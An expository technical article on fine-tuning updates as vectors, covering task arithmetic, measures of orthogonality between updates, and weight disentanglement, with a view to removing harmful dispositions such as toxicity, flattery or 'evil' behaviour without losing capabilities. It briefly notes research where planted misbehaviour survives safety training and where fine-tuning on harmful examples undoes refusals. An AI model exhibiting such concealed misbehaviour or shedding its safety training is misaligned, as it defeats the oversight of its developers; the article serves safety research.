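# The geometry of fine-tuning updates for safety and misalignment

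## Fine-tuning updates as vectors that can be added and subtracted

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input into an output. Developers set the weights in stages. Pretraining adjusts them on a huge body of general text until the model predicts the next word well. Fine-tuning adjusts them further on a much smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose, such as solving mathematics problems. Safety training is fine-tuning aimed at the model's conduct, such as training it to refuse a request for help with a weapon or to reply "I don't know" when it lacks the answer.

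Each fine-tuning run starts from one list of weights and ends with another list of the same length, so anyone who holds both can subtract them. The difference is the task vector, or update:

τ = θ_after − θ_before

θ stands for all the weights of the model. As a vector, τ has a length and makes an angle with every other update to the same model. Researchers have begun to compare the updates from safety training, training on harmful examples and training on useful skills. They hope the angles will show how separate safety, harmful behavior and useful skills are inside a model.

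That hope depends on a distinction between capabilities and dispositions. A capability is something a model can do, measured by its performance on a task. A disposition is a tendency in how the model behaves, such as refusing harmful requests, flattering the user or giving reckless advice. A model that refuses to explain how to pick a lock may still know how. The distinction is sometimes unclear, since a model that makes up facts may have a habit of guessing or may simply lack the knowledge. But it is clear enough to raise the practical problem of how to remove a bad disposition without changing the model's capabilities.

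### Rank and LoRA

The weights of a network sit in matrices, each of which turns one vector of numbers into another. An update to a matrix W is therefore a matrix too, written ΔW, and the singular value decomposition breaks it into simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the part of the input that lies along the direction v, multiplies it by the number σ, and adds the result to the output along the direction u. The v directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the u directions. The decomposition therefore lists the directions along which an update acts and the strength σ of each, by convention with the largest σ first. The rank of the matrix is the number of pieces whose σ is not zero, so a low-rank matrix has only a few such pieces.

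Much fine-tuning forces the update to have low rank. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original matrix and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the update, ΔW = BA. If B has r columns and A has r rows, the rank of the update cannot exceed r. An attention matrix in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, measures 12,288 by 12,288 and holds about 151 million numbers, while a rank-one update to it needs only 24,576.

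A LoRA update is low-rank by construction, so we can't learn anything about the task from its rank alone. It is more informative that restricting the rank barely reduced accuracy. When Hu and colleagues adapted two types of attention matrix in GPT-3, the model scored 73.4% at rank one on a test of turning questions into database queries, against 73.5% at rank 64. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 91.3% and 91.4%. They did not expect this to hold for every task, and gave the example of adapting a model to a different language from the one it was pretrained on.

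Hu and colleagues also compared an update with the pretrained matrix it modified. In one layer of GPT-3, the pretrained matrix had a strength of 0.32 along the directions of a rank-four update, more than the 0.02 it had along random directions but far less than the update's own 6.91. They concluded that fine-tuning amplifies features that the model learned in pretraining but did not emphasize. If the same is true of dispositions, subtracting an update may weaken a tendency without removing the features it was built on.

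### Addition, negation and analogy

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea of doing arithmetic with these differences in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They edited a model by the rule θ_new = θ + λτ, where λ sets the strength of the edit, and tried three ways of making τ.

Adding the task vectors of several fine-tuned models is a way to try to get one model with all their skills. Researchers tested this on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, fine-tuning it separately on eight image classification tasks that ranged from satellite photographs to traffic signs. Adding two task vectors gave a single model that kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the two separately fine-tuned models. Adding all eight kept 91.2% at best, compared with 99.4% for ordinary joint training on the eight tasks.

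Negation subtracts a task vector to make the model worse at what the fine-tuning taught. Analogy combines three task vectors to approximate a fourth. For example, adding the vectors for dog sketches and lion photographs, then subtracting the vector for dog photographs, gives a vector for recognising lion sketches without training on any. Such analogies raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points on average, about as much as a hundred labelled examples would have.

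It is not obvious that any of this should work. The order of the units inside a network is arbitrary, so two networks trained from scratch can compute the same function with their units shuffled, and adding their weights then mixes unrelated things. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey, attribute the success of weight arithmetic mainly to a shared pretrained starting point. It fixes the role of each unit, and fine-tuning then moves the weights so little that the models stay in the same low region of the loss, the error that training reduces. For two fine-tuned models θ₁ and θ₂ and their average, the survey gives a bound:

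loss(average) − mean of the two losses ≤ (L/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

L limits how sharply the loss can curve. Models close together in a gently curved region can therefore be averaged safely, and the bound does not require their updates to be at right angles. Subtraction moves the weights beyond the starting point and away from the region between the two models, so this argument does not cover it. Song and Zheng warn that negating an update too strongly degrades general capabilities.

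### What the first negation experiments removed

Ilharco and colleagues tested negation on a trait close to a disposition, the tendency of GPT-2 (a 2019 OpenAI language model) to produce toxic text. They fine-tuned the model on online comments with high toxicity scores and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. They then sampled a thousand continuations of a provocative opening phrase. To check general ability, they measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better.

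| Edit to GPT-2 Large | Toxic passages | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuning on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Subtracting the toxic task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Training to raise the loss on toxic comments | 0.0% | above 10¹⁰ |
| Adding a random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |

Subtraction reduced toxicity more than fine-tuning on clean comments did and raised perplexity less, while training to raise the loss destroyed the model. Ilharco and colleagues tried a range of strengths and reported the largest one that kept perplexity within 0.5 points of the original. The small rise in perplexity was therefore a condition of the experiment, and the finding is how much toxicity fell within that limit. Toxicity fell less in smaller models. In GPT-2 Small, the share of toxic passages fell only from 3.7% to 2.5%.

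For the image tasks, they used a similar rule, choosing the strongest edit that kept at least 95% of the model's original accuracy on ImageNet, a standard photograph dataset that served as the control. In the largest CLIP model, subtraction lowered average accuracy on the eight target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, and ImageNet accuracy from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector of the same size also lowered ImageNet accuracy to 72.9% but left average target accuracy at 60.9%, which is good evidence that the large drop on the targets depended on the direction of the subtracted vector.

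Results for individual tasks varied widely around the average. Accuracy on handwritten digits dropped from 76.4% to 2.7%, while on SUN397, a set of scenes such as churches and towers, it dropped only from 68.3% to 50.8%. Negation lowered accuracy most on the tasks where fine-tuning had raised it most. Ilharco and colleagues saw this as a limitation of the method, because when a model already shows a behaviour strongly, further fine-tuning on that behaviour gives no clear direction to reverse. For such cases they suggested moving the weights part of the way towards a model trained to raise the loss, which in their image experiments gave an even better trade-off between forgetting and retention. Another edit may therefore remove the same behaviour as negation with less damage to the model's other abilities.

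Ilharco and colleagues also measured the cosine between pairs of CLIP task vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles). Most pairs were close to orthogonal. The largest cosines were between similar tasks, such as the two satellite tasks, or the digit and traffic-sign tasks, which all involve reading digits. They speculated that near-orthogonality lets task vectors be added together with little interference.

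Later work has mostly repeated the observation that task vectors have cosines near zero. *DivMerge* (2025) treats this as common knowledge and takes it as a sign that language tasks can be merged. But *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) found significant correlations between the ordinary task vectors of two smaller CLIP models, and proposed a training penalty to reduce them.

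### Negation in 2026

Task vectors in this original form work only within one architecture, because the weights of two differently built models don't correspond and so can't be subtracted. Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, avoided this limit by transferring the effect of an update instead of the update itself. They showed an image-text model a fixed set of pictures and captions, and recorded how fine-tuning changed the similarity between each picture and each caption. The resulting table has the same shape for every model. To remove a task from another model, they flipped the signs in the table and solved for the change to that model's last layer that best reproduces the flipped table.

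Across six families of models and eight tasks, this edit at full strength lowered accuracy by 35.2 percentage points on the target task, 4.5 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in a hundred classes, and 6.7 on ImageNet. At half strength, it lowered accuracy by 23.0 points on the target task, 1.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on ImageNet. The damage to other tasks grows steeply as erasure nears completion, with the last eight points of forgetting lowering accuracy on a control task by 25 points.

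Park and Cho also tested plain weight subtraction within a single model, which bears more directly on task vectors. It lowered performance on the target by 30.1 points, on ImageNet by 1.6, and on CIFAR-100 by 13.4. Park and Cho's own transferred edit, applied within one model, removed more of the target (36.3 points) and lowered ImageNet by 4.2 points and CIFAR-100 by 2.7. The damage one finds therefore depends on which capabilities one tests, and an experimenter who checked only ImageNet, as Ilharco and colleagues did, would have found little from plain subtraction.

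While those experiments removed capabilities, *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (Perin, Boscaini and colleagues, 2026) tested subtraction on dispositions. It prompted Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to act in an evil way, make up facts or flatter, and had another model score the answers from 0 to 100. Subtracting an ordinary task vector for evil cut the evil score from 95.4 to 8.6, while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell only from 77.1% to 75.9%. Subtracting either of the other two vectors alone reduced accuracy about as little, but subtracting all three together reduced it to 32.9%.

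Perin and colleagues' own method suggests that the three dispositions are not jointly tied to mathematical skill. They built rank-one edits from the difference between the model's internal activity when it shows a trait and when it does not. Applying these edits for all three traits at once brought every trait score below 2 and left mathematics at 79.2%. The earlier damage to mathematics came from the particular vectors used, which evidently carried more than the dispositions they were meant to capture.

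Even when task vectors are nearly orthogonal, subtracting one skill can damage others, at least in robots. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) subtracted single skills from a model that controls a simulated robot arm. Of ten skills, five could be switched off while the others partly survived, three could not be switched off, and subtracting either of the last two disabled every other skill. For the five that could be switched off, the remaining skills kept on average 52% of their original success rate when the robot started from new positions. The average cosine between skill vectors was close to 0.01 in all four groups of tasks, whether or not the other skills survived. In the one skill they retrained, success was back at 85% after 250 training steps, when a model that had never learned the skill was still at zero. This suggests that subtraction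 had suppressed the skill rather than removed it.

### The question for safety

Some dispositions are harder to train away than others. Researchers have deliberately planted misbehaviour in models and found that some of it survives safety training. But refusals are easily undone, and Perin and colleagues note that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety. One proposed explanation is that some dispositions are entangled with useful capabilities, meaning they rely on the same weights. Training cannot change such a disposition without hurting performance, so it tends to leave it in place. A disposition that relies on separate weights can disappear without affecting anything else.

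Update geometry looks like a way to measure this. Take one task vector for a disposition, τ_d, and one for a capability, τ_c. Subtracting λτ_d from the weights moves the model along the direction of τ_c by

−λ ⟨τ_d, τ_c⟩ / ‖τ_c‖

where ⟨τ_d, τ_c⟩ is the inner product of the two vectors. If they are orthogonal, the movement is zero, and the model stays exactly as far along the capability's direction as it was before. The calculation needs only the saved weights and takes far less work than removing the disposition and testing everything the model can do. A large inner product would flag a disposition that will be expensive to remove, and a small one would promise a cheap removal.

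The promise holds only if the weights affect the capability solely through their position along τ_c. That is a strong assumption about a network whose skills come mostly from pretraining, and the robot experiments are evidence against it. It is still unclear how far the assumption can be relaxed, and whether a better measure of overlap than the plain cosine would predict the damage from removal.

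## How to measure whether two updates are orthogonal

Two updates are orthogonal when their inner product is zero, but the inner product of two sets of weights can be defined in more than one way. Researchers also use measures of overlap that are not inner products. These measures can give completely different results for the same pair of updates, so a claim that two updates are "nearly orthogonal" is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used and what value to expect by chance.

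### Cosines

The most common measure treats every weight alike:

cos(τ_a, τ_b) = ⟨τ_a, τ_b⟩ / (‖τ_a‖ ‖τ_b‖)

The inner product in the numerator is the product of the two changes to each weight, summed over all the model's weights. A negative cosine means that moving along one update moves the model backwards along the other.

Comparisons between LoRA updates have to use the product BA, not the separate matrices B and A. *VeFA* (2025) points out that multiplying B by any invertible matrix and A by its inverse leaves the product unchanged, so the separate factors are partly arbitrary. Computing the inner product of two updates takes little compute because ⟨B₁A₁, B₂A₂⟩ = ⟨B₁ᵀB₂, A₁A₂ᵀ⟩, and the matrices on the right have only as many rows and columns as the rank.

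The cosine between two random vectors with n entries has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√n. For 7 billion weights, the standard deviation is about 0.000012. A cosine of 0.001 between two updates is therefore about 84 standard deviations from the mean, but the overlap is still small. If the two updates have the same length, subtracting one from the model's weights moves them back along the other by a thousandth of that length.

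In a space this large, almost any relation between two tasks will be statistically significant. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, therefore reports a floor and a ceiling instead of standard deviations. The experiment used reinforcement learning to train two copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on easier and harder tasks in a set of simulated apps. Random updates of the same shape and rank gave the floor, with cosines below 0.0001. Two checkpoints from a single training run gave the ceiling, with a cosine of about 0.8. The updates from the two trained models had cosines between 0.06 and 0.10, well above chance but much closer to orthogonal than to parallel.

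The cosine also depends on how long training lasts, so two updates can look orthogonal just because training for one of them has barely begun. Ilharco and colleagues found that the direction of a single CLIP update settles early, but the cosine between McClendon's two updates rose from 0.002 after the first round of training to 0.103 after the ninth.

Two checkpoints from one run share much of their path, so 0.8 is a generous upper bound. For a harder test, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, trained four models to comply with harmful requests, once with LoRA and once by changing all the weights, on matched data. They measured the cosine between the directions that separated harmful from harmless training under the two methods. It was 0.951 in one model and between 0.003 and 0.006 in the other three.

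Yet the models had learned much the same thing from both methods. Bao and colleagues used reference updates from one method to rank models trained with the other by the share of harmful examples in their training data, with rank correlations of at least 0.916. A tiny but consistent overlap was evidently enough for this ranking. A cosine near zero between two updates is therefore weak evidence that the models learned different things.

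One can also take the cosine separately in each layer, to find out where in the network two updates agree. Chance values are larger there because a layer has fewer weights: for a single matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, the standard deviation is 0.00024. The whole-model cosine is a weighted sum of the layer cosines:

cos(τ_a, τ_b) = Σ w_ℓ cos_ℓ, with w_ℓ = ‖τ_a,ℓ‖ ‖τ_b,ℓ‖ / (‖τ_a‖ ‖τ_b‖)

Here ℓ indexes the layers, and the layers that both updates change most get the most weight. If a model has two layers, both updates change them equally, and the cosines are 0.5 in one layer and −0.5 in the other, the whole-model cosine is zero even though the updates are strongly related in both layers. McClendon checked for this kind of cancellation across matrix types and found a largest cosine of 0.12, which rules out strong cancellation between types but not between layers.

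### Overlap between subspaces

Another approach compares the main directions of two updates and ignores how each update moves along them. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses two such measures to look for a part of weight space that is specific to safety. Both measures use the output directions, u, from the singular value decomposition.

The first is the energy kept after projection. Take the k strongest u directions of a reference update, such as the one from safety training, and let P be the projection onto the space they span. For another update Δ to the same matrix,

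energy kept = ‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

This is the share of Δ's energy that falls within the reference update's main output directions. Swapping the two updates can change the result. For a random Δ, the expected share is k/d, where d is the number of output dimensions. *No Task Left Behind* (Marczak, Magistri and colleagues, 2025) uses the square root of this share, averaged over layers, and calls it the "subspace alignment ratio". Its values therefore look larger: in a single layer, a ratio of 0.75 corresponds to 56% of the energy.

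Mode subspace overlap compares the main directions of both updates. From each update one keeps just enough u directions to account for a chosen share of its squared strength. If Q_a and Q_b hold these directions as columns, k_a and k_b in number, then

overlap = ‖Q_aᵀQ_b‖² / min(k_a, k_b)

Each entry of Q_aᵀQ_b is the cosine of the angle between a direction of one update and a direction of the other. Squaring the entries discards their signs. The result is 0 when the two spaces are orthogonal and 1 when one contains the other.

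Random subspaces have an expected overlap of max(k_a, k_b)/d. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.01 with 41 directions each, but 0.5 with 2,048 directions each. An overlap of 0.5 would therefore be strong evidence of shared structure in the first case and no evidence in the second. Ponkshe and colleagues plot the overlap for a range of cut-offs beside the chance value. For the projection measure, they add two controls, one with random directions and one with directions chosen at random from the reference update's own. The second control tests whether the reference update's strongest directions are special.

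Cosines and subspace overlap can give opposite answers:

| Pair of updates | Whole-model cosine | Layer cosines | Subspace overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update and its reverse | −1 | −1 in every layer | 1 |
| The same in one layer, reversed in another of equal weight | 0 | 1 and −1 | 1 |
| The same output directions, but inputs at right angles | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two random updates, 41 directions each in 4,096 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0.01 |

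The first row matters most for safety because training that strengthens refusals and training that exactly reverses them would have a subspace overlap of 1. Subspace overlap can show that two updates act in the same subspace, but not whether they reinforce or oppose each other.

The third row arises because the measure uses only the output side of each matrix. The rank-one updates uv₁ᵀ and uv₂ᵀ both write along u, but they respond to different parts of the input. If v₁ and v₂ are at right angles, the inner product is zero. *Model Merging* (2026) describes a measure that includes both sides, called singular task interference:

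STI = ‖(UᵀU − I) Σ (VᵀV − I)‖₁

U and V contain the output and input directions of all the updates, Σ contains their strengths, and I is the identity matrix. If the updates share output directions but no input directions, the last bracket is zero, which makes the score zero. An update and its reverse still get a high score.

Researchers have not settled which of these measures best predicts the effect of adding updates together. Marczak and colleagues added the task vectors of several image models and found no clear correlation between the cosines and how much each task improved. The improvement had a correlation of 0.88 with the alignment ratio between a task's update and the sum, and tasks that shared directions with other tasks did best. McClendon cites an experiment in which overlap was harmful. Xiong and colleagues (2024) raised the cosine between task vectors while holding each task's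 own performance fixed, and the merged model collapsed. Overlap can help or hurt, depending on what the updates do along the directions they share.

### The starting checkpoint

The result depends as much on which model's weights are subtracted as on the measure used. Let the safety update, Δ_A, be the change in weights from a pretrained base model to an aligned model trained to be helpful and safe. Suppose fine-tuning the aligned model on harmful examples reverses exactly half of Δ_A and changes nothing else. The harmful update measured from the aligned model is −½Δ_A, so its cosine with the safety update is −1. If the same fine-tuned model is compared with the base model instead, the update is +½Δ_A and the cosine is +1.

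Measuring from a distant starting point can also make unrelated updates look alike. If two later updates are orthogonal to each other and to Δ_A, and each is a tenth as long as Δ_A, their cosine is zero when measured from the aligned model but 0.99 when measured from the base model, because both differences from the base model include Δ_A.

To find out how later training affected safety, one should measure the later update from the model on which that training began. Ponkshe and colleagues do this, and they measure the safety update from the base model. Because ordinary alignment training also improves general helpfulness, they repeat their tests with a purer safety update, made by training the base model only on answers labelled safe. When an update is subtracted to remove a disposition, it should likewise be measured from the checkpoint just before the training that taught the disposition.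 Subtracting a vector measured from an earlier checkpoint would also remove other things the model learned in between.

### Which inner product suits a network's weights

A deeper problem with the plain inner product is that it depends on how the weights are scaled, even when the scaling doesn't change the network's function. Suppose a network outputs w₂w₁x, with both weights equal to 1, and write each update as a pair of changes to w₁ and w₂. The updates (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal. Doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves the product w₂w₁, and so the function, unchanged, but on the new scale the two updates become (2, ½) and (2, −½). Their inner product is 4 − ¼ = 3.75 and each has squared length 4.25, so their cosine is 3.75/4.25, or about 0.88.

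The two updates point in the same direction in the first layer and in opposite directions in the second, both before and after rescaling. Before rescaling, the layers had equal weight in the overall similarity, so their contributions cancelled. Afterwards, the first layer had sixteen times the weight of the second.

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, allow similar changes. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) describes a continuous family of rescalings that leave a transformer's output unchanged. *VeFA* notes that where matrices in attention layers act only through their product, any invertible matrix can replace the doubling in the example above, with its inverse replacing the halving. This more general change can also alter the layer cosines and subspace overlaps. Shuffling a network's units is less of a problem because it doesn't change the cosine if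 both updates are shuffled the same way.

In practice, researchers compare updates that start from the same checkpoint, so both have the same scale. But that scale is an arbitrary result of how the model was built and pretrained, and a different scale would have given a different cosine for the same two changes in behaviour.

*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) traces such problems to a choice of metric that usually goes unstated. An inner product of two updates has the general form τ_aᵀGτ_b, where the metric G is a matrix that sets how much each direction counts. The plain inner product uses the identity matrix as G, however the weights are scaled. Transforming G together with the weights keeps the inner product the same.

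The Fisher information matrix is a natural choice for G because it makes that adjustment by itself. It measures how strongly small changes to the weights alter the model's output probabilities:

F = E[∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ]

The average is over inputs x from some dataset and outputs y from the model, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to all the weights. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) use F to estimate how much an update Δ damages a behaviour. If the model starts out optimal for that behaviour, a small update increases the loss by approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ. They call ΔᵀFΔ the overlap score.

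In the example with two weights, suppose the output has random noise of variance 1 and x² averages 1. The score is the square of w₂Δ₁ + w₁Δ₂, where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes to the two weights. On the original scale, the update (1, 1) scores (1 + 1)² = 4 and the update (1, −1) scores (1 − 1)² = 0. After the rescaling, the weights are 2 and ½, and the updates score (½·2 + 2·½)² = 4 and (½·2 − 2·½)² = 0. The scores are unchanged because doubling a weight halves the slope with respect to it. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses the same cancellation to measure the curvature of the loss.

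The overlap score compares one update with the behaviour in a dataset. To compare two updates under F, one can use a cosine and replace each inner product τ_aᵀτ_b with τ_aᵀFτ_b. The overlap score has no fixed upper limit, and doubling an update's length quadruples it. A result that Springer and colleagues prove implies that a random update of length η has an expected score of η² times the sum of F's diagonal entries, divided by the number of weights. A high score means little unless compared with that value or with the scores of other updates of the same length.

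The score applies only to small steps. A small step ε along (1, −1) barely changes the product w₂w₁, from 1 to 1 − ε², which is consistent with the score of zero. The full step changes the weights to 2 and 0, so the network outputs zero for every input.

The zero score also means that F assigns zero length to some nonzero changes in the weights. As Kristiadi and colleagues explain, this is typical of networks with more weights than necessary, and F is then not strictly a valid metric. The usual remedy is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix to F, but the score then depends on the scale of the weights again unless one rescales that term along with them.

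A full Fisher matrix for 7 billion weights would have 49 quintillion entries, so Springer and colleagues approximate it. They treat each weight matrix separately, which still protects against rescaling whole layers but misses changes that cancel between layers. In the example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) would both score 2. They also use a random projection to compress each update and each gradient to 4,096 numbers. This introduces errors of about 0.016 in the cosine between them, which is larger than some of the cosines reported above. They suggest this noise as one reason the score missed one of the datasets that damaged safety.

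F also depends on the data used to compute it. Springer and colleagues use 100 safe answers, so their score estimates the damage to safe behaviour. To estimate how removing a disposition would affect performance on mathematics, one would need to compute F on mathematical data. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) makes the same objection to task arithmetic in general, because task arithmetic relies on the plain inner product, while the geometry that governs interference differs from task to task.

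An update ΔW to a single weight matrix changes the output for an input h by ΔWh. If ΔW maps h to zero, the output stays the same, whatever the angle between ΔW and other updates. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) applies this idea when adding an instruction-following task vector to a reasoning model. In 6.4% of answers, plain addition caused the model to omit the marker that ends its reasoning. Removing the parts of the task vector that acted on the model's activations around such markers eliminated these omissions.

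## Weight disentanglement, or updates that do not interfere in behaviour

The angle between two updates describes the weights, but when we remove a disposition we care about behaviour, such as whether the model still answers mathematics questions as it did before. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) defined non-interference in terms of the model's outputs alone and called this property weight disentanglement.

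### The definition and the disentanglement error

Let f(x; θ) be the output of a model with weights θ on an input x, and let θ₀ be the pretrained weights. Each task t has an update τ_t and its own set of inputs D_t, and the sets for different tasks do not overlap. The model is weight disentangled if, for all update strengths α₁, …, α_T in some range,

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ₀ + α_tτ_t) when x is in D_t

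f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ₀) when x is in none of the sets

Suppose someone adds eight updates to an image model, one of them for traffic signs. On a picture of a traffic sign, the model should give the same output as if it had only the traffic-sign update. On a picture that belongs to none of the eight tasks, it should give the same output as the pretrained model. Any difference from these outputs is interference. The definition doesn't restrict how an update changes the model's outputs on its own task, so a disentangled model can still perform badly.

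Real models satisfy the definition only roughly. For two tasks, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure the shortfall with the disentanglement error:

ξ(α₁, α₂) = Σ E_x∼μ_t [ dist( f(x; θ₀ + α_tτ_t), f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) ) ], summed over t = 1, 2

Here μ_t is the distribution of task t's inputs, and E is the average over them. The first output inside dist comes from a model with only task t's update, and the second from a model with both updates. For image classifiers, dist is 0 if the two models predict the same class and 1 otherwise. The error is the share of task 1's images whose predicted class changes when τ₂ is added, plus the share of task 2's images whose predicted class changes when τ₁ is added, so it ranges from 0 to 2. Unlike a cosine, it can only be computed by running the model on data.

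In a small CLIP model, the error was low near the pretrained weights and rose once both strengths exceeded 1. This explains why task arithmetic usually works best at strengths below 1.

Some dispositions fit this definition better than others. Harmful requests are a fairly distinct set of inputs, so it makes sense to ask whether an update that changes refusals leaves behaviour on other inputs unchanged. Flattery fits less well, because a model can flatter the user while answering a mathematics question. That input belongs to both the disposition and the capability, a case the definition does not cover. Ideally, the update would change the answer's tone but not its correctness, which is a condition on parts of the output rather than on separate sets of inputs.

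### Linearised models

One early explanation of task arithmetic was that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network behaves like a linear function of them:

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τᵀJ(x)

J(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at θ₀. It measures how much the output on x would change for a small change in each weight. A linearised model uses the right-hand side in place of the network, so the effects of different updates add together.

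To test this explanation, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the eight-task CLIP experiments of Ilharco and colleagues in three ways. They fine-tuned and edited the ordinary network, they put the ordinary updates into the linearised model, and they fine-tuned the linearised model from the start. The results for the largest CLIP model were:

| Model | Accuracy after adding eight updates | Share of single-task accuracy kept | Target accuracy after negation | ImageNet accuracy after negation |
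|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no edit | 64.4% | – | 64.4% | 75.5% |
| Ordinary network | 85.1% | 88.8% | 18.0% | 72.5% |
| Linearised model with ordinary updates | 75.2% | 90.0% | 12.1% | 71.8% |
| Linearised model, fine-tuned as such | 88.5% | 93.5% | 7.9% | 72.5% |

Putting the updates from ordinary fine-tuning into the linearised model lowered accuracy after addition by about ten points, so the ordinary network relies on nonlinear effects. But the linearised model kept a larger share of its single-task accuracy and lost more of the target task under negation, and its disentanglement error stayed low over a wider range of strengths. Fine-tuning the linearised model directly more than recovered the lost accuracy and kept the lower interference. In the smallest model, this reduced target accuracy after negation from 24.0% to 10.9%, with almost the same ImageNet accuracy (60.7% and 60.8%).

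Linearity alone does not prevent interference, though. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues started from random weights instead of pretrained ones, separately fine-tuned copies of the smallest model averaged 48.5% accuracy on their own tasks, but adding their updates together reduced this to 5.5%, about the same as guessing. The linearised version also failed, dropping from 27.8% to 3.8%. They concluded that models acquire disentanglement in pretraining.

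### An update and a gradient

The linear approximation turns disentanglement into a simple condition. Task j leaves task t alone if adding τ_j makes no difference on t's inputs:

f(x; θ₀ + τ_t + τ_j) = f(x; θ₀ + τ_t) for every x in D_t

Applying the approximation to both sides gives

f(x; θ₀) + τ_tᵀJ(x) + τ_jᵀJ(x) = f(x; θ₀) + τ_tᵀJ(x)

and cancelling the shared terms leaves

τ_jᵀJ(x) = 0 for every x in D_t

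This condition requires an update to be orthogonal to a gradient, rather than to another update, and it must hold for each input separately. The other task's update, τ_t, no longer appears in the condition.

A model with two weights shows the difference. Let the output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so that J(x) is the input x, and let both weights start at zero. Task t has two inputs, (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the right output for both is 1. The shortest update that fits them is τ_t = (1, 0). Task j has one input, (0, 1), for which the right output is also 1, and the shortest update that fits it is τ_j = (0, 1). The two updates are orthogonal, but adding τ_j to a model that already has τ_t changes its outputs on t's inputs from 1 and 1 to 2 and 0. Subtracting τ_j would change them to 0 and 2.

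There is no interference in the other direction, since τ_t has no effect on the input (0, 1). The cosine between the two updates can't capture this asymmetry, because it is the same whichever update comes first.

If the output has random noise of variance 1, the average of (τ_jᵀJ(x))² over task t's inputs is the overlap score that Springer and colleagues compute with the Fisher information matrix. In the example, this score is 1, which correctly indicates interference.

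Orthogonal updates and non-interference do go together when the two tasks' gradients are orthogonal. An update trained in the linearised model is a weighted sum of the gradients on its own training inputs. If every gradient on task j's inputs is orthogonal to every gradient on task t's inputs, then τ_j is orthogonal to all of t's gradients, and adding it does not change the linearised model's outputs on t's inputs. τ_j is also orthogonal to τ_t, since τ_t is a weighted sum of t's gradients, but this is a by-product of the separated gradients and not the reason the updates don't interfere. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found signs of such separation in CLIP. After training on satellite scenes, the functions that the linearised model used for that task were much stronger on satellite scenes than on pictures of cars.

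### Task-feature specialisation and OrthoReg

*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* gives a similar explanation in terms of a network's features. It treats each column of a weight matrix as producing one feature, and assumes that different tasks use entirely different features, which it calls task-feature specialisation.

The proof that specialisation prevents interference splits the total interference τ_jᵀJ(x) into a sum with one term for each column k. Each term is the product of the change that task j made to the column and the column's gradient on x. If task t does not use the column's feature, the gradient is zero. If task j does not use it, training on j leaves the column unchanged. No feature serves both tasks, so every term is zero. The updates are also orthogonal, because they alter different columns.

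The paper derives a further consequence: in the pretrained weights, columns that serve different tasks must be orthogonal. It therefore describes orthogonality as a clue to specialisation, not a cause of disentanglement. As evidence, it reports that the angles between columns in a CLIP model cluster sharply around 90°.

Near-orthogonal columns can't distinguish a disentangled model from an untrained one, because random weights would produce them too. This CLIP model is 768 units wide, and two columns of 768 independent random numbers would typically be within about 2° of a right angle. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that task arithmetic fails completely in networks with random weights.

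Since real tasks share features, the paper proposes OrthoReg, a penalty added during fine-tuning:

penalty = Σ ‖ΔW_ℓᵀΔW_ℓ − I‖², summed over the layers ℓ

ΔW_ℓ is the update to layer ℓ's weight matrix. The penalty is smallest when the update's columns are orthogonal and each has length 1. The penalty doesn't depend on any other task. The paper argues that updates with this structure from separate tasks will tend to be orthogonal to one another, and the cosines between its task vectors are smaller with the penalty.

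OrthoReg improved most of the results. In the largest CLIP model, it raised accuracy after adding eight ordinary updates from 84.1% to 88.2%. Under negation, it reduced target accuracy from 18.1% to 16.3% and raised ImageNet accuracy by a point. It improved negation most when fine-tuning changed only the attention layers, reducing target accuracy from 24.9% to 14.7% and ImageNet accuracy by one point. For updates trained in the linearised model, target accuracy was 8.4% with or without OrthoReg. However, OrthoReg takes less training time than linearisation. On one dataset, ordinary training took 158 minutes, OrthoReg 177 and linearised training 281.

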